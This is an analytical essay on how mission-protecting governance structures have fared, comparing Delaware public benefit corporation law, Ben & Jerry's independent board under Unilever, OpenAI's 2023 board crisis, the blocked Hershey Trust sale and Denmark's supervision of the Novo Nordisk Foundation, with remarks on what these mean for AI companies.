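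Her case could be harder to win because Cook suggested in the ruling that, even under a stricter standard of review, a plaintiff must show that directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests in section 365(a). Read literally, this would protect a board that studied its revenue forecasts and ignored safety. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to balance, and a later judge may treat the remark as a criticism of a complaint that was only about price.

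Cook did not decide whether courts should apply "PBC enhanced scrutiny", his term for examining how reasonably a PBC's directors balanced the three interests when they sold control. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) discusses the question. Even if courts adopt this standard, it probably won't apply to an ordinary product release.

The ruling also protects business partners. Directors who meet section 365(b)'s tests have satisfied their duties, so no one else can be liable for aiding a breach. A cloud provider that pressed a PBC to release a model early could use this defense, although it could still be liable for its own wrongdoing.

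Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* treats the case as the first of its kind. Nobody seems to have tested section 367's minimum shareholding requirement in court, and MPower's plaintiffs easily met it. A single ruling on a weak complaint does not prove that a better-prepared plaintiff would lose, and the Delaware Supreme Court can reverse the Court of Chancery's decisions.

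### Leaving the form

A company can also escape the balancing duty by ceasing to be a PBC. Until 2020, Delaware required a supermajority of stockholders to approve this. Now the board proposes an amendment to the certificate, and holders of a majority of the voting stock can approve it, unless the certificate requires a larger majority.

Allbirds, a shoe company known for its environmental promises, gave up its benefit-corporation status in June 2026. Its stockholders approved the change by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038, according to Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). At the same meeting, they voted to sell the loss-making shoe business. The sale would give them a dividend of about $1.34 a share, and the company would move into computing hardware (Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary*).

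Elon Musk's xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status with less publicity. Musk set the company up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, which is more than Delaware requires. xAI dropped the status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. The public found out the following year, when CNBC reported on the state's records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. xAI's parent has since merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company (Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026)).

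OpenAI and Anthropic could not leave so easily. Their own certificates, not the PBC statute, give the OpenAI Foundation and the directors elected by Anthropic's trust ways to block an exit. Ben & Jerry's tried something similar by contract two decades earlier.

### What Unilever promised

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and built a reputation for progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, a consumer-goods conglomerate, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to entrust its social mission to a board that Unilever did not control.

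Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reconstruct the arrangement from the contracts. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. Independent directors held the other nine, chose their own successors, and could be removed only at the request of a majority of them. They had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand, and they oversaw the company's charitable giving. If Unilever broke the agreement, Ben & Jerry's could ask a court for an injunction.

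Unilever kept every other power. It controlled the company's finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, who directed the staff.

The independent directors could therefore go to court without owning 2% of the stock or waiting for an attorney general. For twenty years they did not need to, because they and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open.

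### The dispute over Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under license since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. In about 2014, activists began pressing the board to end those sales. In July 2020 the board, led by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger could not comply, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on their location.

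On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. At the chief executive's direction, the company also promised in the announcement that it would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and an activist investor, Nelson Peltz, urged Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value. They acknowledge that Unilever had published disappointing financial results at around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss the dispute caused.

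### The lawsuits

Zinger sued Ben & Jerry's and Unilever after the board tried to end his license. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent ownership of the business in Israel and the occupied territory, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand.

On 5 July the board sued Unilever in federal court in New York, arguing that the transfer broke the 2000 agreements. In August a judge refused to block the transfer, ruling that the harm the board predicted was too speculative. The board later added that Unilever had stopped paying the independent directors. The two sides settled in December, so no court decided whether Unilever was entitled to override the board.

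The settlement was confidential, but later court filings revealed some of its terms. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups. Mittal would choose the groups, and Unilever could not unreasonably refuse consent. Unilever refused her first choices in 2023, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable.

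The board sued again in November 2024. It accused Unilever of blocking further donations, stopping four attempts to post about the conflict on social media, and threatening to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, because it said the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

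Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, at the end of 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board. Magnum reportedly planned to choose a new independent chair, who would appoint the other directors.

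The former directors asked the court to let them challenge the changes as part of the 2024 lawsuit, which was still pending when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. If Magnum wins, the directors' right to choose their own successors will have given the board little protection, because the owner could end it by rewriting the bylaws. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Turner v. Victoria* and let an ousted director continue her lawsuit, but that rule covers California charities, and Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont business.

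### The argument against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter call people like Mittal "self-appointed mission guardians". These are people who can overrule investors for the sake of a mission and whom investors cannot replace. Critics of such arrangements usually expect the guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter worry that they may also do too much. Nobody can easily write an incentive that rewards a person for benefiting society, and guardians who answer to nobody may harm investors and defeat their own purpose at once, which the paper calls "double trouble". (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

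The second example is OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's six directors then had complete control of the for-profit company, and investors had been warned to regard their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November, four of the directors told a fifth, Sam Altman, on a video call that they were dismissing him. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, had only a few minutes' notice. The sixth director, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, quit.

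Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One of them replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was defensible under charity law but unlikely to persuade the staff. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and by 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped to remove Altman.

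On 22 November the board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Sutskever later left to found a competing company, as did Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman. Fried told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it" (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026).

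OpenAI fits the pattern less well than Ben & Jerry's. The directors endangered investors, but the company survived and later became worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It is also unclear whether they dismissed Altman mainly over safety. Their stated complaint was about candor, and a board that cannot trust its chief executive has a reason to act whatever its mission. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other motives. They also cannot know how careful OpenAI would have been if the board had kept Altman.

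They think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left the risk in place, because the nonprofit's directors still choose their own successors and control the company. The PBC's directors cannot be liable under its certificate for ignoring profit on safety questions. Fried expects the current directors to behave cautiously in the short run, and worries more about their successors decades from now. He also told Gioino that if the structure makes it hard to list OpenAI's shares at a good price, the company may ask the attorneys general to loosen their conditions.

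### Too much power, or too little

A defender of guardians could argue that Ben & Jerry's directors failed because they had too little power. They could object to a license but did not control the staff, the website or the budget. Unilever could add a sentence to the directors' announcement, stop their pay and transfer the business to Zinger before they got to court. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than succeeding.

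If Unilever had needed the board's signature to transfer the Israeli business, Zinger could not have received the business over the directors' objections. Requiring that signature is therefore a good answer to the charge that guardians defeat their own mission. But it would not have helped investors, who would have borne the boycott and its costs for longer.

The directors may also have exceeded their mandate. The contracts described the mission as "nonpartisan" and required any new aims to be consistent with the company's historical ones, such as sustainable farming and philanthropy. Fried and Reiter argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict did not meet these requirements. The board could cite the mission's promise to "eliminate injustices" in "international communities". A more precise mission would have helped both sides, but an AI mission worded as "benefits all of humanity"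 is no more precise than this one.

OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed and still lost, because they lacked the support of the employees, without whom there was no company to control. A stronger certificate of incorporation would not have given them that support, but a narrower decision might have, since staff are less likely to resign over a month's delay to one model than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive. OpenAI accepted two requests for delays from its Safety and Security Committee without a public fight, which is some evidence for this.

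Fried and Reiter raise another difficulty, which giving guardians more power would not solve. If guardians stop one AI company from pursuing a dangerous but profitable project, a competitor without guardians can take it up, and the engineers can take it with them when they leave.

### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the three have had a public crisis. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such arrangements might work well elsewhere, and predict only that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They favor giving investors an override like the one Anthropic's investors had before its listing.

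Ben & Jerry's is the only one of the three with a long record, and its arrangement worked for most of that time. Its successes are also harder to count than its failures. A boycott makes headlines around the world, but the public learns that a factory stayed open after a private objection only if someone mentions it in a lawsuit. A safety committee's decision to delay a model is similarly hard to see from outside. The paper is therefore better evidence that guardians can fail badly than of how often they do.

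The paper also excludes companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, on the ground that the foundations controlling them want roughly what other investors want. This makes the comparison with OpenAI closer but omits companies where self-appointed controllers and outside stockholders have coexisted for decades.

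## Hershey

In July 2002 the charity that controls the Hershey chocolate company decided to sell it. Other stockholders were delighted, because a buyer would probably pay far more than the market price. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, and the charity gave up within eight weeks.

### A school that controls a chocolate company

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine created a trust in 1909 to run a boarding school for orphan boys in Derry Township, Pennsylvania, where he had built his factory and a town around it. They had no children, and in 1918, after Catherine's death, he gave the trust nearly everything he owned, including company stock worth $60 million, as Klick and Sitkoff (2008) recount in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*. The school now takes needy girls as well as boys.

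By 2002 the trust owned 31 percent of the company's common stock but had 77 percent of the votes, according to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*. The difference came from a second class of stock with extra votes. Hershey shares made up more than half of the trust's $5.8 billion, which supported a school of about 1,300 students.

The trustee is the Hershey Trust Company, and the school's managers are drawn from its directors (both groups are called the trustees here). Milton Hershey left the trust company's stock to the school trust, so the trust owns its trustee and no outside stockholder can vote the directors out. *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock* (Tiarsmith, 2026) put the trust's assets at about $23.6 billion in October 2026 and reported that the trust still controlled the chocolate company.

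### The plan to sell

The trustees wanted to diversify. A trust with most of its money in one company takes a risk it could avoid at almost no cost. If ten companies in unrelated industries are equally risky and have the same expected return, an investor who splits her money equally among them gets the same expected return as from one, with a tenth of the variance. The collapses of Enron and WorldCom had made the trustees more aware of this risk. The attorney general's own office had reportedly urged them to diversify in December 2001.

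The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the plan on 25 July. The trust company confirmed it the same day, saying it had "fiduciary responsibilities to diversify and protect the assets of the trust", according to Education Week (2002). The founding deed gave the trustees "full power and authority" over investments and did not require them to keep the company.

The company's chief executive publicly disagreed with the plan. Residents and workers feared that a buyer would close the town's century-old factory and organized a "Derail the Sale" campaign. Six former trustees and the school's alumni association also objected. Mike Fisher, the attorney general and the Republican candidate for governor that November, came out against the sale, as did his Democratic opponent.

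Fisher met several trustees on 6 August and proposed other ways to diversify. They considered his ideas for a day and decided to continue pursuing a sale. On 12 August he petitioned the Orphans' Court, the division of the county court that supervises trusts, to make the trustees explain why a sale should not need the court's approval. The court agreed to hear the question. On 23 August, with final bids only weeks away, Fisher asked it to stop the trustees from committing to a sale in the meantime.

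### The injunction

Fisher's main witness was Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company. He testified that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close less efficient plants, probably starting with the old one in Hershey. Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction the next day, 4 September.

The appeals court's opinion, by Colins (2002), in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, lists what a plaintiff in Pennsylvania must show to get a preliminary injunction:

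- the order is necessary to prevent immediate and irreparable harm that money could not compensate;
- refusing it would do more harm than granting it;
- it restores the situation that existed just before the dispute;
- the wrong is manifest, and the order is a reasonable way to stop it;
- the plaintiff has a clear right to relief, which normally means he is likely to win.

Morgan applied the last requirement loosely. He held that if Fisher met the others, the case only had to raise "substantial legal questions". This helped Fisher, because legal experts quoted in the press doubted that he would win.

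Morgan wanted to prevent "the adverse economic and social impact" on the company's employees and the surrounding community. The deed, however, named the school as the trust's purpose, not the town or the factory. Morgan reasoned that the general public is nonetheless the beneficiary of every charitable trust, so an attorney general could ask whether a trustee's decision was "inimical to the public interest", even if the deed authorized it.

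The trustees replied, taking the more orthodox view, that the public benefits when a trust achieves its charitable purpose, not from the jobs its investments provide. The American Law Institute later used a thinly disguised version of the Hershey case as an example in a draft of its principles for nonprofits, and concluded that the board could sell because supporting the town was not one of the school's purposes. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* complained that the attorney general and the courts had turned basic principles of trust law "upside down".

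Morgan's other concerns fitted the written purpose better. Milton Hershey had kept control of the company until he died in 1945 and put the school, the company and the trustee in one small town, so a sale might go against his intentions. (Philanthropy Roundtable points out that he had considered selling more than once.) The school also did not seem to need the money. In 1999 its president had sworn that the trust's accumulated income, about $750 million, was more than enough to run the school forever. The trustees had not explained why they could not sell some shares and keep control. Pennsylvania's statutory duty to diversify, enacted in 1999, did not apply to older trusts.

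Morgan left these questions for a full hearing. His order let the bidding continue but barred the trustees from entering into any "agreement or other understanding" to sell. He compared undoing a completed sale to reconstructing a broken egg.

### The appeal and the end of the sale

The trustees appealed to the Commonwealth Court, which upheld the injunction on 18 September by four votes to one. The court would reverse only if Morgan had no "apparently reasonable grounds", and the majority could not say that he had none. Colins acknowledged that the trustees had raised an important question, whether an attorney general may block a lawful sale in the name of the public, but did not answer it.

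Judge Pellegrini dissented. He thought an attorney general could intervene only if trustees broke the terms of the trust, or if the terms themselves were against the public interest. In his view, Fisher should have waited for an actual agreement and then challenged it, because otherwise an attorney general could take part in the decisions of every charity in Pennsylvania as if he were a trustee.

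By then there was no sale left to block, because on 17 September the trustees had voted ten to seven, after a ten-hour meeting, to reject both bids. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, had offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury had together offered $10.5 billion. The trustees' chairman had received death threats and was living with an armed guard, so the lawsuit was only part of the pressure on them.

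In October Morgan dissolved the injunction, which no longer had a purpose. He ordered the trustees to give the attorney general "prompt written notice" if they again intended to sell control, and called them "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve", according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. The following month Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. The four new trustees all came from central Pennsylvania.

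### The law on selling control

Fisher had also drafted a change in the law during the case. The Herald-Standard's *Judge issues temporary restraining order against Hershey sale* described it as allowing trustees to consider a community's interests, but the version the governor signed on 6 November 2002 requires trustees of a charitable trust, when making investment decisions, to consider, where relevant, an asset's "economic impact as a principal business enterprise on the community".

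The law originally made it very hard to sell a controlling stake if the attorney general objected. The trustees had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale was necessary both to keep the company viable and to protect the trust's assets or purpose. Klick and Sitkoff call this "a radical departure from orthodox principles".

The legislature amended these provisions in 2004. Under the later text, in Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Prudent investor rule* (2021), the attorney general has the burden of proof. He only has to show it is more likely than not that the company does not need the sale to remain viable, and that a court must stop the sale to protect the charitable purpose or to make the trustees follow the investment rules, including the rule about the community.

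The procedure still favors the attorney general. Trustees must give him at least 60 days' notice before completing a sale, and the company must give its Pennsylvania employees 30 days' notice. If he sues within 30 days of receiving his notice, the trustees lose their authority to complete the deal while the case is pending. He therefore does not have to win an emergency injunction, as Fisher had to.

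### What the intervention cost

Klick and Sitkoff used the company's share price to estimate what blocking the sale had cost. Their method, an event study, separates the effect of a piece of news from ordinary movements in the market. They took the 100 trading days before the news and estimated how Hershey's daily return had varied with that of the S&P 500 index:

*expected return = λ + φ × market return*

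Here λ is a constant for Hershey and φ measures how strongly its shares followed the market. The "abnormal" return on a given day is the actual return minus the expected one. They focused on three days:

| Date in 2002 | News | Closing price | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Plan to sell | $78.30 | −0.2% | +25.3% | +25.5% |
| 4 September | Injunction | $72.51 | +0.6% | −4.1% | −4.7% |
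| 18 September | Sale abandoned | $65.00 | −0.2% | −11.9% | −11.8% |

Shares in three of Hershey's competitors also rose unusually on 25 July, and adjusting for this reduced Hershey's abnormal return that day to 22.6 percent. Klick and Sitkoff then compared the three days with 600 randomly chosen ones. The returns on the first and last days were still highly unusual, but a fall as unusual as the one on the day of the injunction would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time.

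They concluded that investors valued the company at $2.7 billion more when they expected the trustees to give up control. The trust's share of that was about $850 million, or 15 percent of its assets. In their view, the trustees had failed to use their votes to maximize the company's value, and Fisher then made the loss permanent. They quote Brody's joke that "A.G." stands for "aspiring governor". Fisher ran for governor, advertising that he had saved more than 6,000 jobs, and lost by almost ten points.

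The dollar figures are somewhat too high because Klick and Sitkoff multiplied 25.5 percent by the company's value after the price had jumped. Using the previous day's price gives a loss of about $2.2 billion, of which the trust's share is roughly $700 million. The trust's loss was a missed gain, since the shares started at $62.50 and ended at $65.00. The study also cannot separate the effect of Fisher's lawsuit from the effect of the local protests.

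Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge that prices do not show why investors valued the company more highly. Investors may have expected better management, savings from a merger, or a buyer who would overpay. Klick and Sitkoff argue that the trustees passed up available money in any of these cases. They also warn against assuming that other charities lose as much, because they studied only one.

August Memmi, a Derry Township supervisor, answered that people outside Pennsylvania might not understand what the company meant to the town. "If Hershey goes away, we lose that identity", he told Florida Trend's *Business Beat*. An event study does not measure a town's identity or what workers would lose if a factory closed. But Memmi's point does not explain why a fund for needy children should pay to protect the town's identity or its workers. The trust's control of the company did not guarantee jobs either.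 In 2007 Hershey announced layoffs, plant closings in the United States and a new factory in Mexico.

Morgan's opinion suggests a better reply, which is that the trust already had more income than the school could use, so another $700 million would not obviously have helped any child. This answers the complaint about lost money, but not the one about risk. A trust that depends on one company can be rich for decades and then lose much of its income when the school needs it. The trust's growth since 2002 does not show that keeping the stock was the better choice, because a diversified fund would have grown too.

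### The alumni try to enforce an agreement

Around 1990, long before the sale, the alumni association came to believe that the trustees were diverting money from orphans and asked the attorney general to investigate. His office concluded that the trustees were not acting consistently with the trust's intent. According to Pellegrini in *In Re Milton Hershey School*, the trustees signed an agreement with the attorney general in 2002 that, among other things, prohibited conflicts of interest.

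A year later the attorney general and the trustees replaced the 2002 agreement with one that essentially canceled it. The association sued to restore the 2002 terms. The Orphans' Court ruled that it had no standing, but in 2005 the Commonwealth Court disagreed, 4–3. Pellegrini, who had wanted to limit the attorney general's power in 2002, wrote for the majority, which found that the association had a "special interest" in the trust because of its 70-year relationship with the school and its role in exposing the earlier problems. The majority also considered how effective the attorney general had been.

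Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed that decision in December 2006. Justice Eakin explained in FindLaw's *In re Milton Hershey School and Hershey Trust Company* that the deed did not mention the association and ended children's benefits when they finished school. The association had nothing to gain or lose from the case. The Hersheys had not intended a "shadow board" of graduates who could challenge the trustees in court. If the alumni disliked the new agreement, their real complaint was about the attorney general, and they could only try to persuade him.

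Attorneys general from several other states had urged the court to rule this way, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Alumni Denied Right to Challenge School*. They had an interest in remaining the main enforcers. The ruling left nobody able to sue when an attorney general gave up protections he had negotiated. California's MOU with OpenAI has the same weakness, because the two parties can end it by agreement.

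### Oversight since 2006

In 2013 the attorney general's office ended an investigation of the trustees' conduct that had covered the trust's purchase of a golf course, and the trustees accepted new rules on pay and conflicts of interest. In July 2016, after another investigation, they accepted a second agreement that included a ten-year limit on board service. That summer the food company Mondelez offered about $23 billion for Hershey. Hershey's board rejected the offer, and Mondelez gave up in August, before the law on selling control could apply.

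The trust still has more money than its school readily uses. In 1999 Morgan refused to let the trustees spend some of the surplus on a research institute, because he thought the founders had not intended it. In October 2020 a judge approved a $350 million plan for six free childcare centers. Protect The Hersheys' Children, an advocacy group, argues that plenty of children already qualify for the school, and that the school passes over many of them because it prefers "high-performing" applicants. That complaint is about whether the trust serves its written purpose, but under the 2006 ruling the group would probably lack standing to sue over it.

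In testimony, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2023) still describes the public as charities' "ultimate beneficiary". But it now links this idea to charities' missions and says its role is to make sure charities lawfully pursue them. That is closer to Pellegrini's view than to Fisher's 2002 argument.

### Stopping a sale and supervising a company

If the OpenAI Foundation tried to give up control of OpenAI, an attorney general could follow much of Fisher's approach by suing before anyone signed, asking the judge only to preserve the existing situation, and pointing out how hard the deal would be to reverse. Courts in California and Delaware would apply their own tests rather than Pennsylvania's. The attorney general would also have less help from the rules, because the MOU provides 21 days' notice instead of 60, and filing a lawsuit would not by itself suspend the deal.

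On the merits, though, he would have a stronger case than Fisher did. Fisher had to argue that a trust for a school also owed something to a town. OpenAI's written purpose is to benefit all of humanity, so a serious danger to the public is evidence that the directors are neglecting that purpose.

Local politics could still distort an attorney general's judgment. Fisher defended jobs in his state, and California's attorney general might likewise fight harder to keep OpenAI in the state than to make it delay a model.

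Even a successful injunction would keep the Foundation in control but would not make the directors use that control well. Hershey's trustees kept 77 percent of the votes after 2002, and Klick and Sitkoff's main criticism was that they had never used them effectively.

Safety practices are much harder for a court to supervise than a sale. Morgan could prohibit the sale in one order, and everyone would have known if the trustees had disobeyed it. If a judge ordered OpenAI to test its models properly, someone would have to check each new test, with access to the company's staff and enough expertise to recognize a bad one. The attorney general's office had similar difficulty improving the Hershey trustees' conduct. Fisher stopped the sale in less than two months, but the office was still negotiating rules on conflicts of interest more than a decade later. Publishing a powerful model's weights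 is the safety decision most like a sale, because nobody can recall them afterward, and a judge could block publication with a single order.

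## Novo Nordisk and Bosch

Pennsylvania's attorney general mostly investigated Hershey's trustees after a complaint or before a planned sale. Denmark, by contrast, has a government agency that permanently supervises foundations that own companies. It supervises the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In Germany, a charity owns about 94 percent of the engineering company Bosch. The charity has given its votes to a separate body, and no foundation regulator supervises it.

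### A foundation whose purpose includes a business

A Danish foundation has no owners. Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) defines it as a self-governing body that has its own assets, "irrevocably separated from the founder", and supports one or more specified purposes. A foundation counts as an enterprise foundation if it runs a business or controls a company.

The first purpose in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* is to provide "a stable basis" for the commercial and research activities of Novo Nordisk, its sister company Novonesis, and other companies in which the foundation has a large stake or influence. Its other purposes are to support medical research, research hospitals for diabetes in Denmark, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Keeping most of its wealth in two companies is therefore part of the foundation's job,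 whereas Hershey's trustees, who invest on behalf of a school, had to defend a similar concentration.

The foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, which holds its stakes in both companies. In March 2026 it had 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77.1 percent of the votes, according to Sørensen (2026), who chairs the foundation. He put the foundation's total assets at 694 billion Danish kroner (€93 billion).

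Novo Holdings' extra votes come from Novo Nordisk's A shares, which carry ten votes each, while the listed B shares carry one. The A shares make up 107.5 million kroner of the company's 446.5 million kroner of share capital, or 24 percent, but carry 76 percent of the votes. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, and the rest of its votes come from B shares.

The articles make this control hard to give up. The foundation may never sell its shares in Novo Holdings, and must stop Novo Holdings from selling its A shares. It may give up control of either company only through a transaction such as a merger or a capital increase, and only if its board considers this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. The Danish foundation regulator and two-thirds of the board must agree. By contrast, the OpenAI nonprofit's board can give up its controlling shares without anyone else's permission.

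Seven of the foundation's ten directors serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and employees of the Novo companies elect the other three, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ* explains. The seven are self-appointed, as the directors at Ben & Jerry's were, but the foundation has a regulator.

### What the Danish regulator can do

Denmark's 2014 Act on Commercial Foundations, consolidated in March 2025 as Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, makes the Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen) the supervisor of commercial foundations. Section 38 requires a foundation's board to serve only the foundation's purposes and interests. This resembles the MOU's rule for safety decisions at OpenAI's PBC, but Section 38 covers every decision the foundation's board makes, and directors who break it can be fined.

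The authority can demand any information it needs for its work. Under section 25, it can also appoint investigators to examine particular matters at the foundation's expense. The investigators can require the foundation's management to answer questions, including about the companies the foundation controls.

The authority also gets information from auditors. Under section 74, a foundation's auditor must immediately report violations of the law or the statutes (the foundation's articles), unless they are trivial or the foundation corrects them at once. The auditor must also report any well-founded suspicion that directors may be liable for damages or a crime. By contrast, American attorneys general often depend on a director, an employee or a journalist to tell them about a problem. Danish auditors, however, are more likely to notice missing money than a badly designed test of an AI model.

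If a board breaks the law or its own statutes, the authority can order it to comply and can impose daily or weekly fines on directors who do not. It can also remove a director without a court order if he has acted in a way that makes him unworthy of the position, has proved unsuitable, or does not meet the requirements in the statutes. The director can appeal to an administrative board within four weeks or go to court. If nobody fills a vacancy as the statutes require, the authority fills it.

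Under section 89, a board needs the authority's prior approval to change the statutes, even if the statutes say otherwise. Changing the purposes also requires the consent of the Department of Civil Affairs and, for the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a unanimous board. Section 61 requires the authority's prior approval for any "extraordinary" act that could endanger the foundation's existence or its ability to follow its statutes.

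The authority can also decide that the foundation should sue its own directors for damages. Only the board shares this power, so Denmark has a single outside enforcer, much as Delaware does. Unlike Delaware's, the Danish enforcer can do a great deal without suing anyone.

Under the Act, the board decides everything else, including the foundation's strategy, new directors, grants, and how it votes its shares. The authority may intervene when a board has broken the rules, but not merely because it disagrees with a business decision. "Unsuitable" is vague enough that an ambitious regulator could go further, although a director removed for poor judgment would probably appeal.

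In February 2026 the business minister proposed changes to the Act. The bill, Erhvervsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), would expressly require a board to carry out the foundation's purposes. It would allow a purpose to be changed only if following it had become impossible, difficult or inappropriate, a test the 2025 text does not contain. But the Department of Civil Affairs would no longer have to consent, so boards would need approval from one agency instead of two.

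### The regulator at work

In its decisions, the authority deals with much the same misconduct that American attorneys general prefer to pursue. In the Emilie og Peter Lunds Fond case, Erhvervsstyrelsen (2024) found that the chair had personally done administrative and legal work for the foundation. The Act generally forbids a chair to take on other jobs for the foundation, so the authority told the board to reorganize. The authority had also asked in July 2022 how the board handled the chair's conflict of interest, and the board replied three months later that the question had never come up.

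Erhvervsstyrelsen (2017) investigated whether another foundation's grants, loans and payments between 2014 and 2016, including its dealings with its founder, had broken the law or the foundation's statutes. The decision's title mentions the removal of board members and their liability for damages.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation brought the authority a harder question in 2024. Denmark's government had asked the foundation to help pay for buying farmland and turning it into nature reserves, but its statutes do not mention nature. The foundation was willing to give up to 10 billion kroner over about ten years, more than the 9.1 billion it had awarded for all causes in 2023.

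The foundation's lawyers, Plesner, argued in *Anmodning om Erhvervsstyrelsens bekræftelse eller samtykke til ekstraordinær disposition* (2024) that the loss of nature and species harms people, so fighting it is a humanitarian and social purpose. They also thought the grant was too small to endanger the foundation. But they conceded that the wording of the foundation's purposes might make the grant an extraordinary act under section 61. They asked the authority to either confirm that it was not extraordinary or consent to it, because the foundation did not want anyone to question the grant later.

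The foundation decided to support the project. In October, after press coverage of how it had reached that decision, it wrote to the authority to explain (Novo Nordisk Fonden, 2024). According to the letter, the government first made contact in April, and Sørensen told the other directors about the project at a board meeting on 16 May.

A cautious AI charity could use an advance ruling of this kind to find out whether a new contract or a stock listing fits its purpose before committing itself. But the case also raises doubt about the regulator's independence, because one part of the Danish government wanted the money and an agency of another ministry had to decide whether the foundation could lawfully give it. Unlike Pennsylvania's attorney general in the Hershey case, a permanent regulator does not face voters, but it still works for a government with its own interests.

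### The foundation replaces Novo Nordisk's board

In 2025 the foundation used its votes to take charge of the company. Novo Nordisk had lost its lead in weight-loss drugs to the American firm Eli Lilly, and its share price was falling. Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) reported that Sørensen, a former Novo Nordisk chief executive, pressed that summer for the quick appointment of a new one, Mike Doustdar. Sørensen also joined the company's board as an observer, according to Fortune (2025).

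The two boards then disagreed about who should sit on the company's board. Helge Lund, the company's chair, wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Lund, the vice chair and five other independent directors would leave. It acknowledged that the foundation's control of the votes had influenced the decision. Only the chief executive of Novo Holdings and four directors elected by employees stayed.

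Stockholders elected Sørensen chair on 14 November, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Some investors protested that he would have too much power, since he also chaired the foundation. He said he planned to stay for two to three years.

Under the foundation's principles, Novo Nordisk should have an independent chair. The foundation called Sørensen's appointment a temporary exception, justified by the company's need for someone who knew the business and the industry. He left the board of Novo Holdings so that he would not be a chair at all three levels of the group.

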